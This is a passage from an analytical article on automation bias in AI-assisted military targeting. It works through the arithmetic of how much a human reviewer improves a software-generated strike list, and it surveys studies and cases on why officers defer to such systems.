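The table shows how the result changes for 1,000 nominations, still assuming that she never rejects a correct one.

| Wrong nominations | Approved list if she catches 20% of errors | Approved list if she catches 60% of errors |
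|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 98.4% correct, 16 wrong | 99.2% correct, 8 wrong |
| 100 (10%) | 91.8% correct, 80 wrong | 95.7% correct, 40 wrong |
| 300 (30%) | 74.5% correct, 240 wrong | 85.4% correct, 120 wrong |

At ten minutes per file, the whole list takes about 167 hours to review. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors would prevent a wrongful strike roughly every 56 minutes if 30 per cent of nominations were wrong, but only one every 14 hours if 2 per cent were. A commander under pressure could easily decide that one every 14 hours isn't worth the staff time, although each error the reviewer catches may save a family.

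The two quantities are probably not independent, because better software may make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Real reviewers also reject correct nominations. A reviewer who rejects 20 per cent of the list at random removes, on average, 20 of the 100 wrong nominations and 180 correct ones. He catches as many errors as the reviewer in the first example without exercising any judgement. Of the 800 nominations he approves, 720 are correct, so his list is still only 90 per cent accurate. Fewer innocent people die, but only because the army attacks fewer targets.

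### Good and bad reasons to defer

An officer may be right to defer to software that is usually right. Say that the software classifies 90 per cent of people correctly, while an officer working from the same file would classify 75 per cent correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, the software alone is right in

1,000 × 0.90 × 0.25 = 225,

and the officer alone is right in

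1,000 × 0.10 × 0.75 = 75.

So when they disagree, the software is right three times out of four. If the officer always followed his own view, his accuracy would fall from 90 to 75 per cent. Shaw and Nave likewise write that deferring to a statistically superior system may be optimal.

But if he always defers, there is no reason to have him review the list. He improves the list only if he can recognise some of the 75 cases in which he is right and the software is wrong, which usually requires information that the software doesn't have, such as an informant's report that the man drives a taxi.

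Deferring to a machine therefore seems reasonable if you have evidence of how well it does on similar cases and would still change your mind if you found evidence that it was wrong in this one. The participants who followed the guessing robot had no such evidence of its performance, so they trusted it too much, but they may have been trying hard to get the answer right. Someone abandons judgement when nothing in the file could lead him to say no. The Israeli officer B. came close to this, because he checked only for a woman's voice.

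The officer's superiors had said that officers could rely on the list. When standing procedures require staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the bad result to decisions higher up, not to the operator's automation bias. The officer may still have a duty to object, but training him to be more sceptical wouldn't help much if his orders forbade him to act on his doubts.

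A good record also can't settle whether to attack. An officer who accepts that a man is 90 per cent likely to be a fighter must still decide whether to accept a one-in-ten chance of killing an innocent man, along with whoever else is in the house. If the screen offers only a button for approving the nomination, an officer who defers to the machine about who the man is can easily end up deferring to it about whether to attack him. The Belgian experiments did ask participants to weigh lives against a military gain. The AI made no significant difference to how often they attacked in the study of time pressure, but it influenced cadets' choices in the researchers' other experiment that year.

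### From students to trained staff

Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from one of its case studies that interfaces contribute to it even among highly trained users such as pilots. In a 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, a researcher who had worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years warned that the part of the job left to humans can be hard to prepare for and to perform. The West Point cadets had military training, but they were students, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the study with sergeants and more experienced officers.

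Participants in these studies used an unfamiliar adviser only briefly, whereas a targeting officer might use the same software for months. He could learn where it tends to fail, as B. did with phones that had changed hands, or he could stop checking its recommendations because it is nearly always right. The laboratory advisers were wrong about half the time, so the experiments can't show how well people notice an error that occurs once in fifty files.

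Nobody dies in a simulation, whether a participant fires by mistake or holds fire. Real staff might check more carefully because they know someone will die. They might also check less if they are grieving, or if rockets are landing on their own towns while they read the file. Holbrook and colleagues say their participants took the task seriously, but concede the task wasn't particularly stressful and bore no resemblance to how armed forces identify targets.

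Participants also decided alone, whereas an officer on a targeting staff may get a useful warning from a colleague, or may approve a weak nomination because he assumes the analysts and the lawyer have already checked it. In all these experiments, the machine made a recommendation that people could accept or reject. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gave no alert. Some Central Command staff reportedly made this kind of mistake before the strike on the school at Minab, when they expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence.
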